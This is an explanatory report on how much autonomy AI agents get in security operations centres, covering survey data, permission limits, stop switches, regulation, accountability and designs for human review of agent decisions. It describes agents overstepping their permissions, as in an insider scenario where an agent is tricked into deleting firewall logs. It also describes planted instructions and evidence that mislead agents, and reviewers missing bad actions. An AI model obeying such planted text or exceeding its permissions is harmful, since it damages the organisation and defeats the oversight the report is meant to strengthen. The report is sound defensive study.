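*C* is the task's complexity, *R* its risk and *T* the analysts' trust in the AI, each between 0 and 1. The two *λ* values are weights. Suppose both weights are 0.5, and shutting down a payments server has a complexity of 0.6 and a risk of 1. If trust is 0.5, *A* is 0.6. This is level 2, so a person has to approve the shutdown. If trust rises to 0.9, *A* becomes 0.92, and the same shutdown moves to level 4.

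Giving an agent more autonomy as trust in it grows is a poor way to set permissions, because a mistaken shutdown does the same harm however much the agent is trusted. With complete trust, the formula gives full autonomy for any action, however dangerous. Trust also depends partly on how well the AI explains itself, and a wrong verdict can come with a persuasive explanation. The formula also leaves out the damage an attacker would do during a review, which the threshold rule for containment takes into account. The five levels are still a useful vocabulary.

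### Several levels in one SOC

Mohsin and colleagues suggest high autonomy (0.8–1.0) for blocking an address already known to be malicious, moderate (0.4–0.7) for classifying phishing emails, and low (0.1–0.3) for investigating an attack on a previously unknown software flaw.

Hanna's company might use three levels in her case. The agent could end her sessions immediately (level 3), because the worst result is that she has to sign in again. It could prepare to remove the outside app's access but wait for an analyst (level 2), because a whole department might depend on the app. It could recommend that somebody warn the suppliers (level 1), because the message has legal and commercial consequences that the security team can't judge alone.

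Because the harm also depends on the target, a workable policy lists pairs of actions and targets.

Closing an alert belongs on that list too. An agent that dismisses alerts without review works at level 3 or above for dismissals, even if it cannot change anything on a machine.

### What organisations allow

Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, summarises the vendor-commissioned survey of 250 security staff cited earlier, which the research firm ViB carried out. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) identifies the sponsor as Prophet Security, which sells a SOC agent and employs Kohgadai as its director of product marketing. Among teams already running AI, the most it may do is:

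| What the AI may do | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| Triage only, with no power to change anything | 13% |
| Recommend actions that a person carries out | 44% |
| Carry out low-risk actions by itself | 30% |
| Carry out low- and medium-risk actions by itself | 13% |

Of these teams, 43% let the AI take some actions without approval, and none gave it full unsupervised autonomy. In answer to a separate question, 57% said a person reviews every verdict, so the two groups can overlap. A team can let the agent isolate a laptop immediately and still have an analyst review the verdict before closing the case.

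Only 40% of respondents ran AI in their SOC, so these shares describe about 100 people. With a sample that small, the true figure behind the 43% could easily be from 33% to 53%. Kohgadai's summary also doesn't define "low-risk", and one company may count isolating a laptop as low-risk while another calls it medium-risk.

In a second vendor's survey, Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 14% of security professionals said AI could act independently in their SOC, including some remediation, and 70% said it could act with human approval. The 14% looks much lower than the 43% in Prophet's survey, but much of the gap comes from the choice of group. Darktrace's figure is a share of all respondents, while Prophet's is a share of the 40% running AI, which is about 17% of everyone asked. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of chief information security officers reported independent action,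 compared with 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate how much freedom the AI has, which is plausible because analysts work with the tools every day.

In Torq's *2026 AI SOC Leadership Report Highlights* (2026), also from a vendor, more than nine in ten security leaders were confident in AI for tasks such as remediation, but fewer than four in ten used it for them. Vectra AI cites a Black Hat USA 2026 talk in which an experienced team of engineers at a large online platform reported abandoning "unconstrained agent autonomy" for a more restricted design.

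### The argument for acting without approval

The case for letting an agent act first rests on four premises:

1. Attackers do serious damage before a person can approve a response.
2. The agent's verdict is reliable enough to act on.
3. A wrong action is cheap to undo.
4. Later supervision catches the errors.

Intruders take about half an hour on average to move from the first compromised machine to another (the "breakout time"), so a ten-minute wait for approval can decide whether they reach a second machine. According to an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, confirming every action also burdens analysts and leaves gaps when they are busy or off duty. Requiring approval can then recreate the backlog that the AI was meant to clear.

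But a playbook acts just as fast and is easier to predict, so the need for speed does not by itself justify letting a language model decide. The playbook's weakness is that it responds to the alert alone. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts with 100 real attacks, a playbook that isolated a machine for every alert would do so in 9,900 harmless cases. If it acted only after Amazon's agent classified the alert as malicious, that number would fall to about 2,630. The agent is therefore useful when the alert alone is weak evidence of an attack. When a file exactly matches known malware, the playbook is probably the better choice.

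Letting an agent act without approval assumes that its verdict is reliable enough. In Barnes's containment test, between 17% and 44% of the models' containment actions hit a wrong target, and attackers can raise that share by planting evidence. Defenders of unapproved action can reply that the reliability needed depends on the action, since under the threshold rule a 1% chance of an attack can justify isolating an ordinary laptop.

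A SOC can also measure reliability by running the agent at level 2 first and counting how often its proposals are wrong. If 300 proposals in a row are right, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because an agent with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of such a run. A busy SOC might collect 300 proposals in a year for a common, mild action such as isolating a laptop, but it will never collect that many for a rare, drastic one such as shutting down a domain controller. The count also has to start again when the vendor changes the model, and a good record on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how the agent will perform against attackers who know how to mislead it.

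Many teams have weaker evidence than this. In Kohgadai's figures, 32% of teams compare the AI's verdicts with labelled data or staged attacks, 19% rely on the vendor's accuracy figures, and 5% have no formal validation. Teams could give more than one answer, so some of the 19% may do other checks.

The case for letting an agent act without asking is stronger when a wrong action is easy to undo. Google reversed its mistaken suspension of Railway in minutes, but Railway's customers waited until the next morning for service to return. A company can reduce this risk by choosing a narrower action and giving it a time limit. For example, an isolation might end after an hour unless a person renews it, which limits the harm from a mistake nobody notices. The software should page somebody well before the hour is up, or an intruder can wait for the isolation to expire. A time limit doesn't help with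 deletions, and it helps little with a server that takes half a day to restart properly.

Supervision after an agent has acted can miss its errors. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Reviewers may also lose attention after a long run of correct actions. Many wrong containments come to light even if reviewers miss them, because an employee who can't work will phone the help desk. There is no such call when the agent wrongly dismisses an alert, or when it quarantines a legitimate email by mistake, unless the software tells the recipient about the email.

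| Action | Do all four premises hold? |
|---|---|
| End an ordinary employee's sessions | Yes |
| Isolate an ordinary employee's laptop | Usually, if the laptop can still receive the command to reconnect |
| Quarantine a suspicious email | Yes, if the recipient gets a notice and can ask for it back |
| Block one unfamiliar address for an hour | Yes, unless other important services share the address |
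| Disable an account that software uses | No; the programs that depend on it may fail and need restarting |
| Shut down a payments server | No; the lost business remains after the restart |
| Delete a file, a mailbox rule or a log | No; deletion may be permanent and can destroy evidence |
| Close an alert | No; closing it quickly stops no attacker, and a missed attack may stay hidden |

The first four rows assume one target at a time, since isolating a thousand laptops at once would be hard to undo. The threshold rule can still favour shutting down the payments server if an attack is likely and nobody can review the case until morning. The company would then accept a known risk of serious harm, so a person should make that choice in advance and write down the conditions. Closing alerts without review needs a different justification, such as having too few people to read them all, and separate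 evidence about how many attacks the agent misses.

### Limits that hold when the agent is wrong

An agent instructed never to isolate a server may still try to do so because of a planted message or a mistake. The attempt fails if the agent's login lacks permission to isolate servers and software outside the agent enforces that limit.

Each agent first needs its own identity. If three agents and two administrators share one login, the logs can't show who disabled an account, and cancelling the login stops all five. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate cryptographic keys for each agent, short-lived credentials for powerful actions, and checking identity and permission at every request. Checking only at start-up would let an agent keep using a permission the company has since withdrawn.

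Each identity should have only the rights its task needs. The agent that investigates Hanna's account has to read sign-in records and mailbox logs, but it doesn't need to change either. A second agent could have the right to end sessions, but only for ordinary employees' accounts. No agent should be able to edit the logs of its own actions or extend its own rights.

In a scenario from the partner agencies, a company without such limits gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and, "while you are at it", clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't allowed to delete those logs, but the agent is, and it deletes them. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted program that misuses its permissions because someone with fewer permissions tricked it. To prevent this, the software has to check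 the permissions of both the agent and the person asking.

A cap on how many actions an agent may take per hour limits the damage from a repeated error. If a faulty detection flags a thousand laptops and the agent may isolate five an hour, only five people are taken offline in the first hour, which gives somebody time to look into the fault. The cap should cover all the company's agents together, because ten agents with a cap of five each could isolate fifty laptops an hour. An attacker could use up the cap by provoking five false isolations and then start the real attack. Reaching the cap should therefore page a person immediately, and that person needs a way to contain further machines by hand.

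A stop switch is the last of these limits. In a statement after the Hugging Face attack, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called for ways to interrupt or halt agents. The switch has to work from outside the agent, by cancelling its credentials and any queued actions, and the agent must be unable to turn it off. It does not reverse what the agent has already done, so the person who presses it also needs a list of recent actions. Alerts keep arriving after the agent stops, and somebody has to triage them. A company that has cut its first-tier staff may be unwilling to use the switch because it has too few people to do that work.

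### When the right to write a rule became the right to act

Permissions can fail because the product doesn't enforce them. *CVE-2026-72665* (2026), as listed by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one such flaw in Kibana, the interface customers use for Elastic's security software. A CVE is a numbered record in the public catalogue of software flaws. This one dates from 13 August 2026 and has a high severity score, 8.1 out of 10.

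In Elastic's software, a detection rule can trigger a response action on a machine. Users normally need special rights to run such actions or to query machines directly, but a flaw let anyone who could write and run detection rules trigger them without those rights. Depending on the action, they could obtain information from the machines or change the machines' state.

The entry concerns user accounts and doesn't mention AI agents, but the problem matters for agents because vendors want them to write and tune detection rules. If a company had allowed an agent to write rules but not to respond, the agent would have been at level 1 or 2 for containment on paper. Yet a single planted instruction could have led it to write a rule that acted on machines across the company, with no approval step.

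Reading the list of permissions would not have revealed this. A SOC can find some of these gaps by logging in with the agent's credentials in a test environment and trying every forbidden action, including by indirect routes such as rules, scheduled tasks and playbooks. It should repeat the test after each update. Because the test can miss unknown routes, there is also good reason to keep an action cap that works separately from the product's own permissions.

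### What official texts ask for

The agencies published their joint guidance on 1 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes it as their first on securing agentic AI. It is advice with no legal force, and on several points it is stricter than current practice:

- Organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access.
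- The system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, and the agent has no say in this.
- A person approves high-impact actions beforehand. The examples include resetting systems and deleting critical records.
- Requests to delete logs wait until a person has reviewed them.
- Agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain.

Taken literally, the first point would rule out most SOC agents, because mailbox and sign-in records are sensitive and a SOC protects critical systems. The agencies wrote for organisations using agents of every kind. Vectra AI points out that government texts so far cover securing agents but contain little about running a SOC with them. The Australian agency was more encouraging in a later statement. It called agents a potential "force multiplier for cyber defenders" and advised companies to start with lower-risk uses and give agents more freedom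 as assurance improves. Supervised triage and the reversible actions in the table fit that advice reasonably well.

Stopping when uncertain is riskier for a SOC agent than for, say, an agent that pays invoices, where a pause rarely does much harm. Pausing during a break-in leaves the intruder free to continue, so the SOC agent needs a mild action it can take while it waits, such as ending a session.

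For moderately risky actions, the agencies suggest having several agents agree, and adding human approval when the stakes are high. Agreement is weak protection if the agents share a model and evidence. In one of AIDA's failures, the challenger and the judge both accepted a wrong dismissal for that reason.

Other official advice more readily allows supervision after an agent has acted. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, which covers Australian government bodies, accepts a human either in the loop or on the loop. It calls for ways to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions, and for documented accountability for autonomous decisions.

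The US standards agency NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Crowell & Moring expect it and other developments to raise compliance demands, and they advise companies to record how they reduced the risks. NIST's older guidance on zero trust, which the joint guidance recommends, already applies to permissions. Under zero trust, a request from inside the company's network gets the same checks as one from outside. NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies unless a contract or law requires it.

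The EU AI Act is binding and places strict duties on high-risk systems, including human oversight and record-keeping. An ordinary SOC agent probably falls outside the high-risk rules. Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

That is less certain for an agent that judges employees, because Annex III also covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. Investigating one suspicious sign-in to Hanna's account is very different from such monitoring. An agent that scored every employee's risk of being an insider threat and sent the scores to managers would be much closer to it, and the company would need legal advice before using such an agent.

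### Who answers for a wrong action

An agent can't pay compensation or lose its job, so responsibility falls on the people and companies around it. The joint guidance tells organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, but lets them decide who holds each.

Suppose an agent disables the payroll software's account at 3 a.m. and salaries arrive a day late. The executive who approved the rule allowing this is accountable for accepting the risk. If the account was missing from the register of critical accounts, whoever maintains the register answers for the gap. The analyst on call had no part in the agent's decision, so she answers only for what she did after she was paged. The vendor may be liable under its contract, for example if it changed the model without the promised notice.

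At level 2, the analyst who approves an action shares responsibility for it, but that is fair only if she had the time, evidence and authority to refuse. If she had only 20 seconds and a one-line summary, whoever designed the approval step is more responsible than she is.

Using an outside provider makes it harder to settle what an agent may do alone and who answers for it. In Darktrace's survey, 85% of security professionals preferred to get new SOC capabilities as a managed service. The provider's agent may then act on a server whose importance only the customer understands. The contract should specify which actions the provider may take alone, who at the customer can approve the rest at night, and who pays for a mistaken shutdown.

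No one can be held to account for an agent's action without a record of what happened. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when several agents share a task, scattered logs can make it hard to find which one caused an error. Running the agent again may not show what happened, because the same prompt can produce a different action. When an agent acts, the software therefore has to record the agent's identity, the action and its target, the evidence the agent had fetched, the versions of the model and its instructions, the rule that allowed the action, and the name of the person who approved that rule.

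## Designing human review of what agents escalate and close

The alerts an agent escalates and the alerts it closes both need human review. Escalated alerts arrive in the analysts' queue, but analysts usually don't see the closed ones, even though mistakes there are harder to correct.

### Four points at which a person can step in

| Design | What it can catch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | Any wrong action, before it does harm | Every response waits, and people may start approving by habit |
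| A person approves only certain types of action | Wrong actions of the most harmful types | Somebody has to sort actions and targets into types, and mistaken mild actions go ahead |
| The agent announces an action, and a person can veto it within a set time | Wrong actions that somebody notices in time | The attacker keeps working during the wait, and silence counts as consent |
| A person audits a sample afterwards | Repeated mistakes, including wrongly closed alerts | The first mistakes have already done their harm |

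Suppose an agent proposes 40 actions a day, of which 36 are mild, such as ending an employee's sessions, and 4 affect servers. Reviewing all of them at ten minutes each would take almost seven hours. Reviewing only the server actions would take 40 minutes, or two hours if analysts spent three times as long on each. For containment, the best starting point is probably to require approval only for the more serious types of action and to audit the mild ones.

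A veto period, during which a person can cancel an agent's planned action, suits changes that can wait, such as a new detection rule that the agent would switch on the next day. It is less useful against an active intruder. If nobody is watching at 3 a.m., a 15-minute period gives the intruder 15 extra minutes and the agent still acts without review.

Approvals and vetoes don't cover closed alerts unless the SOC also treats closing an alert as an action. Vectra AI reports a survey in which 57% of teams did this by reviewing every verdict, while 40% had senior analysts spot-check a sample. How well either approach works depends on how many alerts people have time to read.

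### How much people can review

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and its agent escalates 18.4% of them, the share that AIDA escalated in its main test. At ten minutes each, the 1,840 escalations take about 307 hours a day. If each analyst can spend six hours of a shift on reviews, the SOC needs about 51 analysts on duty every day. A team of ten, the top of the usual range for team size, would have just under two minutes for each escalation.

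The workload depends on the base rate, which was 18% in AIDA's test. At 1%, with the same error rates, AIDA would escalate about 213 alerts a day, and six analysts could review them in 36 hours of combined work. Reviewing the escalations from Amazon's agent, which passes on far more harmless alerts, would take 455 hours in the same SOC. A buyer should measure this workload on its own alerts before choosing a review design.

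When agents escalate more alerts than analysts can handle, the analysts either rush or fall behind. Ghifiardi and Rachman propose an explicit cap of 10%, 30% or 50% on the share of reviewed alerts that turn out to be harmless. This protects analysts' time, but an agent can meet the cap by escalating only the most obvious attacks, so a SOC that uses one also has to measure how many attacks the agent closes as harmless.

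### Finding attacks among closed alerts

If a share *q* of closed alerts hides attacks, the chance that *n* random checks find none of them is (1 − *q*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, a SOC needs

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*).

| Share of closed alerts that hide attacks | Checks needed | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 427 | 71 hours |
| 0.04% | About 7,500 | About 1,250 hours |

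The first row matches AIDA's main test, in which Tsegai and colleagues found 7 attack alerts among the 1,017 that AIDA closed. The second row matches Amazon's agent in a queue where 1% of alerts are attacks. That agent would close about 7,270 of 10,000 alerts a day, so the sample would be larger than a day's closures. Spread over a month, the sample would require 250 checks and 42 hours of work a day.

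Finding no attacks in a sample of closed alerts is only weak reassurance. If reviewers check 427 closed alerts and find no attack, the SOC can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.7% of closed alerts hide one. For an agent that closes 8,160 alerts a day, that could still mean up to 57 missed attack alerts daily. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they see. If they recognise only half, the SOC needs 855 checks to reach the same conclusion.

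A SOC can find missed attacks with less work by checking risky closures more often. Risky closures include alerts the agent closed after a search returned nothing, alerts where a log source sent no data, and alerts where the only harmless explanation came from text an attacker could have written. Suppose 0.04% of closures hide attacks and half of these are in the riskiest tenth. Checking about 1,500 closures from that tenth would then give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The SOC still needs to check some of the rest at random, because its idea of what is risky may be wrong.

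Another model could also help choose what to check. Ghifiardi and Rachman compared three ways of ranking alerts and found that their top-ranked alerts barely overlapped. One method, a detector of unusual alerts, picked 8,456 that the other two did not, and analysts had judged 94.9% of these to be threats. But the detector relied heavily on the category the SIEM had assigned, and without it ranked alerts worse than chance. A SOC that already gives its agent the category might gain little from such a detector.

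Ideally, a sample of the alerts the agent has closed should appear in reviewers' normal queue without the agent's verdict. An analyst who knows the agent has already closed an alert may look for reasons to agree.

### Whether people notice a bad action

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, because a long run of harmless cases leads them to expect the next one to be harmless too. Two large datasets show how well people catch an agent's bad actions, though both concern coding agents rather than agents in a SOC.

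Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

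An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers rejected only six that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. The article does not include the number of harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the experiment. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing approvals with its own classifier. The testers were not protecting their own projects, and analysts guarding their employer's servers may well be more careful. Still, the drop during long sessions is a warning for any SOC that asks for hundreds of approvals.

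Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People may pay more attention to a few larger decisions, although they probably reject many plans because they want something different rather than because the plan is dangerous. Frequent requests also lead people to turn off the check. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either bypassed approvals altogether or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

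The other data comes from a browser game in which players approve or block a coding agent's commands under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 of these decisions. The average player missed a third of the threats, and 7% of players approved everything. Players could easily catch more threats by blocking more commands. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

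Players most often missed a command with a routine name, "npm run analyze". The history just above the request showed that it would send data to an outside server, but 64.7% approved it. An analyst asked to approve "run standard cleanup" faces the same problem, so the request should list the files, accounts and machines the action will change.

The players caught about two-thirds of the threats, while Anthropic's testers caught about one in seven. The gap may be partly because threats were more common in the game, where they made up about 34% of the commands, while each tester saw only one threat. But the players also knew they were looking for threats, and the two groups saw different commands, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

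Some designs try to make people read before they approve. *Stop Pressing 1*, another DEF CON 34 poster, by Sabri, has people type what they expect the agent to do before they can approve it. Software then checks this prediction against the actual action. The study compares this method with an ordinary confirmation button and with questions written by the agent, which a hijacked agent could use to mislead the reviewer. It plants bad actions, such as a changed setting or a misleading summary, and counts how many of them reviewers catch and how many harmless requests they wrongly flag.

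The abstracts give no results. One version of the study is a pilot in high school computer science classes, so it can't show how trained analysts would behave. In a related talk, Sabri limits such questions to high-risk actions and recommends rate limits and logs for agents that people only monitor. That is sensible, because analysts who had to type a prediction for each of 1,840 escalations would soon do that out of habit too.

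### The warnings at Target

A review can also fail after somebody has recognised the attack. In November 2013, attackers entered the network of the American retailer Target with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They took data on about 40 million payment cards and personal details of up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff wrote the main official account, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014).

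| 2013 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 November | The attackers first got into Target's network |
| About 28 November | Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour involving one of its servers |
| 30 November | The attackers installed malware on that server to move stolen data out, and a detection product from FireEye raised urgent alerts |
| 2–3 December | The attackers updated the malware twice, with more urgent alerts, and stolen data began to leave the network |
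| 12 December | The Justice Department contacted Target, whose officials testified that they had not known of the breach until then |

According to the report, Target's security team did not react to the FireEye alerts and had not allowed the product to delete the malware automatically. Dice's *Target Bosses Ignored IT Alert of Impending Breach* (2014) adds that a team in Bangalore documented the intrusion and warned the lead security team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. A second warning followed the alerts of 2 December. Both accounts take the story of the alerts from Bloomberg, so they don't confirm each other.

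Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, gave the committee a somewhat different account. Star Tribune's *Target missed multiple data breach warnings, Senate report says* quotes him as saying that some of the intruders' activity had reached the SOC and that security officials had evaluated it. Target was now questioning their judgements. So the Minneapolis team may have read the warnings and decided they didn't matter.

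Target's detection software worked, and the alerts reached people who could have acted. The first urgent alerts came about two days before the first known transfer of data out of the network. A better detector would not have helped much. Target needed a named person who had to decide by a set time and record the reason, and a fallback if no decision came.

### An AI companion in a university SOC

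*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how analysts review an agent's work. Two doctoral students spent about fourteen months as first-tier analysts in the SOC of a large university, where most analysts are students. They built an agent, the Companion, around their own work and invited other experienced analysts to use it for the last four months.

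The Companion is a ReAct agent. Given a ticket number, it looks up outside addresses in threat databases, searches the SIEM for the machine involved, and traces that machine to its owner. It then drafts a report in the SOC's usual format. It can only read data and call a fixed set of functions, so a failed run wastes time but changes nothing. It ran on a single computer inside the SOC, mostly with the open-weight model GLM-4.7-Flash, so names and internal addresses never left the university. Analysts could follow every step and write their own instructions for the investigation and the report.

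Six analysts used the Companion on 108 tickets between 29 April and 31 July 2026, and three of them handled 100 of those. Use was voluntary, so the tickets are not a random sample. Analysts may have chosen the ones they expected it to handle well.

At first, analysts brought the Companion only three tickets in more than four weeks, and one analyst insisted on rerunning every lookup by hand. The Companion was reporting the results as text, which a model can invent. On 28 May, the researchers made the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted, as analysts do in their own reports. The model could not produce images, so a screenshot showed that the lookup had happened. Analysts then brought it 105 tickets in about two months and kept at least some of its screenshots on 90% of them. By the last four weeks of measurement, the SOC was using the Companion for 47.9% of its tickets.

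The timing suggests that evidence people can check quickly matters a great deal for adoption, although a change in one SOC is not a controlled test. A screenshot shows that the agent looked something up, but not whether it looked up the right thing or missed another record.

Analysts reused the Companion's text more often than they accepted its verdicts or recommendations. They reused all or part of the draft on 98 tickets (91%), kept the verdict on 72 (67%) and kept the recommendation on 74 (69%). On the 34 tickets where they did not keep the recommendation, they deleted the recommended action and filed the report without one. They never added an action that the Companion had not recommended.

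The published counts also reveal the direction of the disagreements:

| Companion's draft verdict | Analyst filed benign | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign: 38 tickets | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain: 40 tickets | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious: 30 tickets | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to a less alarming one. They accepted all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts. The Companion may have been right about all 38, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so we can't tell from the study whether it missed attacks that the analysts then overlooked.

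Many of the analysts' changes were reasonable. Of the 26 uncertain drafts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from the same rule, which detects a service for making a computer reachable from the internet. The Companion treated this as suspicious, but the analysts knew that students often set up such services. In four of the seven cases that the Companion labelled malicious and the analyst labelled benign, the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

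On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty before filing the report. They may have resolved it with local knowledge, but a later reader would not know that the Companion had been uncertain. The final report should keep the uncertainty and add the fact that resolved it.

Analysts caught some errors. The Companion once named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and an analyst found the error by asking where the address came from. It also once reported malware on a machine after misreading a reference link in the alert. On 12 tickets, analysts supplied missing details by hand. But they questioned or redirected the Companion on only 17 tickets. On most of the others, they waited for the draft, then used it or wrote their own.

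Analysts reused more of the agent's draft when an analyst had written its instructions. The median similarity between draft and final report was 98.2% with those instructions and 69.8% with the original ones. A report written from scratch still scored around 50%, because it covered the same incident. Higher similarity may mean that analysts found the drafts more useful, but it doesn't show that the drafts were more accurate, because analysts can instruct an agent to write what they already expect to read.

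The effect on time is uncertain:

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the Companion | Analyst's own estimate by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of case |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex |

Banstola and colleagues estimate a time saving of 30–50% for these three analysts. The measured times include interruptions, so the real saving could be larger. But the manual times are estimates from interviews, and nobody timed similar tickets without the Companion. A2 said the tool left more time to go deeper into a ticket, and later said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." A SOC with analysts like A2 should have them work some tickets by hand, to keep the skill and to have a comparison for the agent.

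Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the worry that analysts will trust AI too much. The early suspicion and the corrected drafts partly support this. But managers had chosen experienced analysts partly to lower the risk of missed errors, and the tool had no official approval, which probably made people cautious. The researchers also built the tool and worked alongside its users.

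### A design for an escalation

The design below uses this evidence where it can. Some of it has support from tests or real cases, and some is only judgement.

| Part of the design | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer sees original records first | Evidence from one SOC that analysts use such reports more; none that they catch more errors |
| Software lists the searches the agent did not run | Judgement, based on how often agents search too narrowly |
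| A separate model writes the strongest contrary reading | Judgement; AIDA's challenger brought no clear gain, and the test had no human reviewers |
| The reviewer records a view before seeing the verdict | Judgement; Sabri is studying a similar step |
| Each case has a named owner, a deadline and a fallback | The Target case supports the need; the exact times are judgement |
| The SOC plants test cases | Evidence from coding that they expose careless approval; none that they cure it |
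| Analysts record why they overrule the agent | Judgement, with an example in the university SOC |
| The agent loses authority after a set number of failures | The probabilities can be calculated; the acceptable miss rate is judgement |

**What the reviewer sees.** Suppose the agent has ended all the sessions on Hanna's account at 9:52, as the company's rules allow, and now asks an analyst to approve the rest of the cleanup. The analyst would see this:

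| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Reset the password, switch off the forwarding rule and close the case? |
| Records | Office sign-in at 8:55; Lisbon sign-in at 9:42; rule created by the Lisbon session at 9:51. Each line opens the stored log entry. |
| Not checked | Outside apps with access to the mailbox; changes to sign-in methods |
| Strongest harmless explanation | Hanna used a private VPN and made the rule herself. This doesn't explain why the rule hides the originals from her. A phone call to Hanna could settle it. |
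| Harm if the verdict is wrong | Hanna has to choose a new password, and her forwarding stops |
| Agent's verdict | Hidden until the analyst has recorded a view |

The "not checked" line would have prompted the analyst to look for the outside app that the agent missed. Ordinary software should write this line by comparing the saved queries with a standard list of checks for account takeovers. The list will be incomplete, so somebody should add to it whenever an investigation turns up something new.

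For an alert the agent recommends closing, the contrary reading should be the strongest case that an attack took place. Whoever writes it should receive the records but not the agent's reasoning, as AIDA's challenger does. A model can make a weak argument sound strong, so every point needs a link to a record or a statement that none exists.

Hiding the agent's verdict from the analyst only partly works, because the analyst can infer from an escalation that the agent found the alert suspicious. It also takes extra time, so a SOC could do it only for drastic actions and for the sample of closed alerts, where an independent opinion matters most.

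Each escalation goes to one named analyst, with a named deputy. If the proposed action affects a server, the person responsible for the service it runs must also be reachable, because the security team may not know what would stop working. The analyst has to act, close the case with a reason, or hand it to another named person who accepts it; opening the message doesn't count as a response.

If nobody answers an alert about a suspected break-in, the software might page the deputy after five minutes and the shift manager after ten. If there is still no answer, it takes a mild action that the company has approved in advance, such as blocking one address for an hour, and keeps paging. It never closes an unanswered alert. The times should depend on how quickly the attacker could do harm, and half an hour is too long for many break-ins.

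A SOC can measure reviewers' attention by planting cases with known answers in the normal queue. Some should contain a real attack technique with a convincing benign verdict, and others a harmless event with a convincing malicious verdict. Without the harmless cases, an analyst could score perfectly by calling every case malicious.

Suppose ten analysts each receive 20 planted attacks a month and together catch 170 of the 200. Their true catch rate is probably between 80% and 90%. An analyst who reviews 36 cases a day would spend less than 3% of the month on planted attacks. The software has to intercept any action an analyst takes on a planted attack, so that nobody isolates a real machine. Managers should use the results to fix the queue or the display before they blame individuals. For example, if analysts catch fewer attacks late in every shift, they probably have too many cases.

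**Recorded overrides.** When analysts overrule the agent, they choose a reason and cite the record or local fact behind it. In the university SOC, these reasons would quickly have shown that one rule caused 15 of the uncertain drafts. The SOC could then have told the agent that students often use such services. It shouldn't tell the agent to close every alert of this kind, because an intruder can use the same service. The instruction should cover only student machines and expire unless somebody renews it. The SOC should also count how often analysts overrule benign verdicts. If they never do, somebody else should recheck a sample.

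The company should decide how many failures would make it withdraw the agent's authority before it sees any test results, because a team that depends on the agent will be tempted to excuse failures. For example, it could stage 60 varied attacks every three months and stop letting the agent close alerts if the agent closes seven or more of the alerts those attacks produce. The table shows how often agents of different quality would fail this test, assuming the 60 results are independent.

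| Share of staged attacks the agent would catch in the long run | Chance of losing authority in one test |
|---|---|
| 95% | 3% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 80% | 97% |

The test separates a good agent from a poor one, but it is unreliable for an agent in between. More staged attacks would help, provided they differ from one another. A company that can't accept missing one attack in twenty needs a stricter limit and a larger test. Some failures should also be enough to fail an agent on their own, such as acting on a forbidden server or dismissing a real break-in that did serious harm.

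An agent that loses this authority can keep investigating and recommending while people decide. If it fails on only one type of alert, the company can withdraw its authority for that type alone. Withdrawing all of its authority would send another 8,160 alerts a day to the analysts in the earlier example. The analysts could not read them all, so they would have to start with alerts from the most important machines and record which alerts nobody had checked. The agent should have to pass a test with new attacks before it regains its authority, because the vendor may have tuned it on the old ones.
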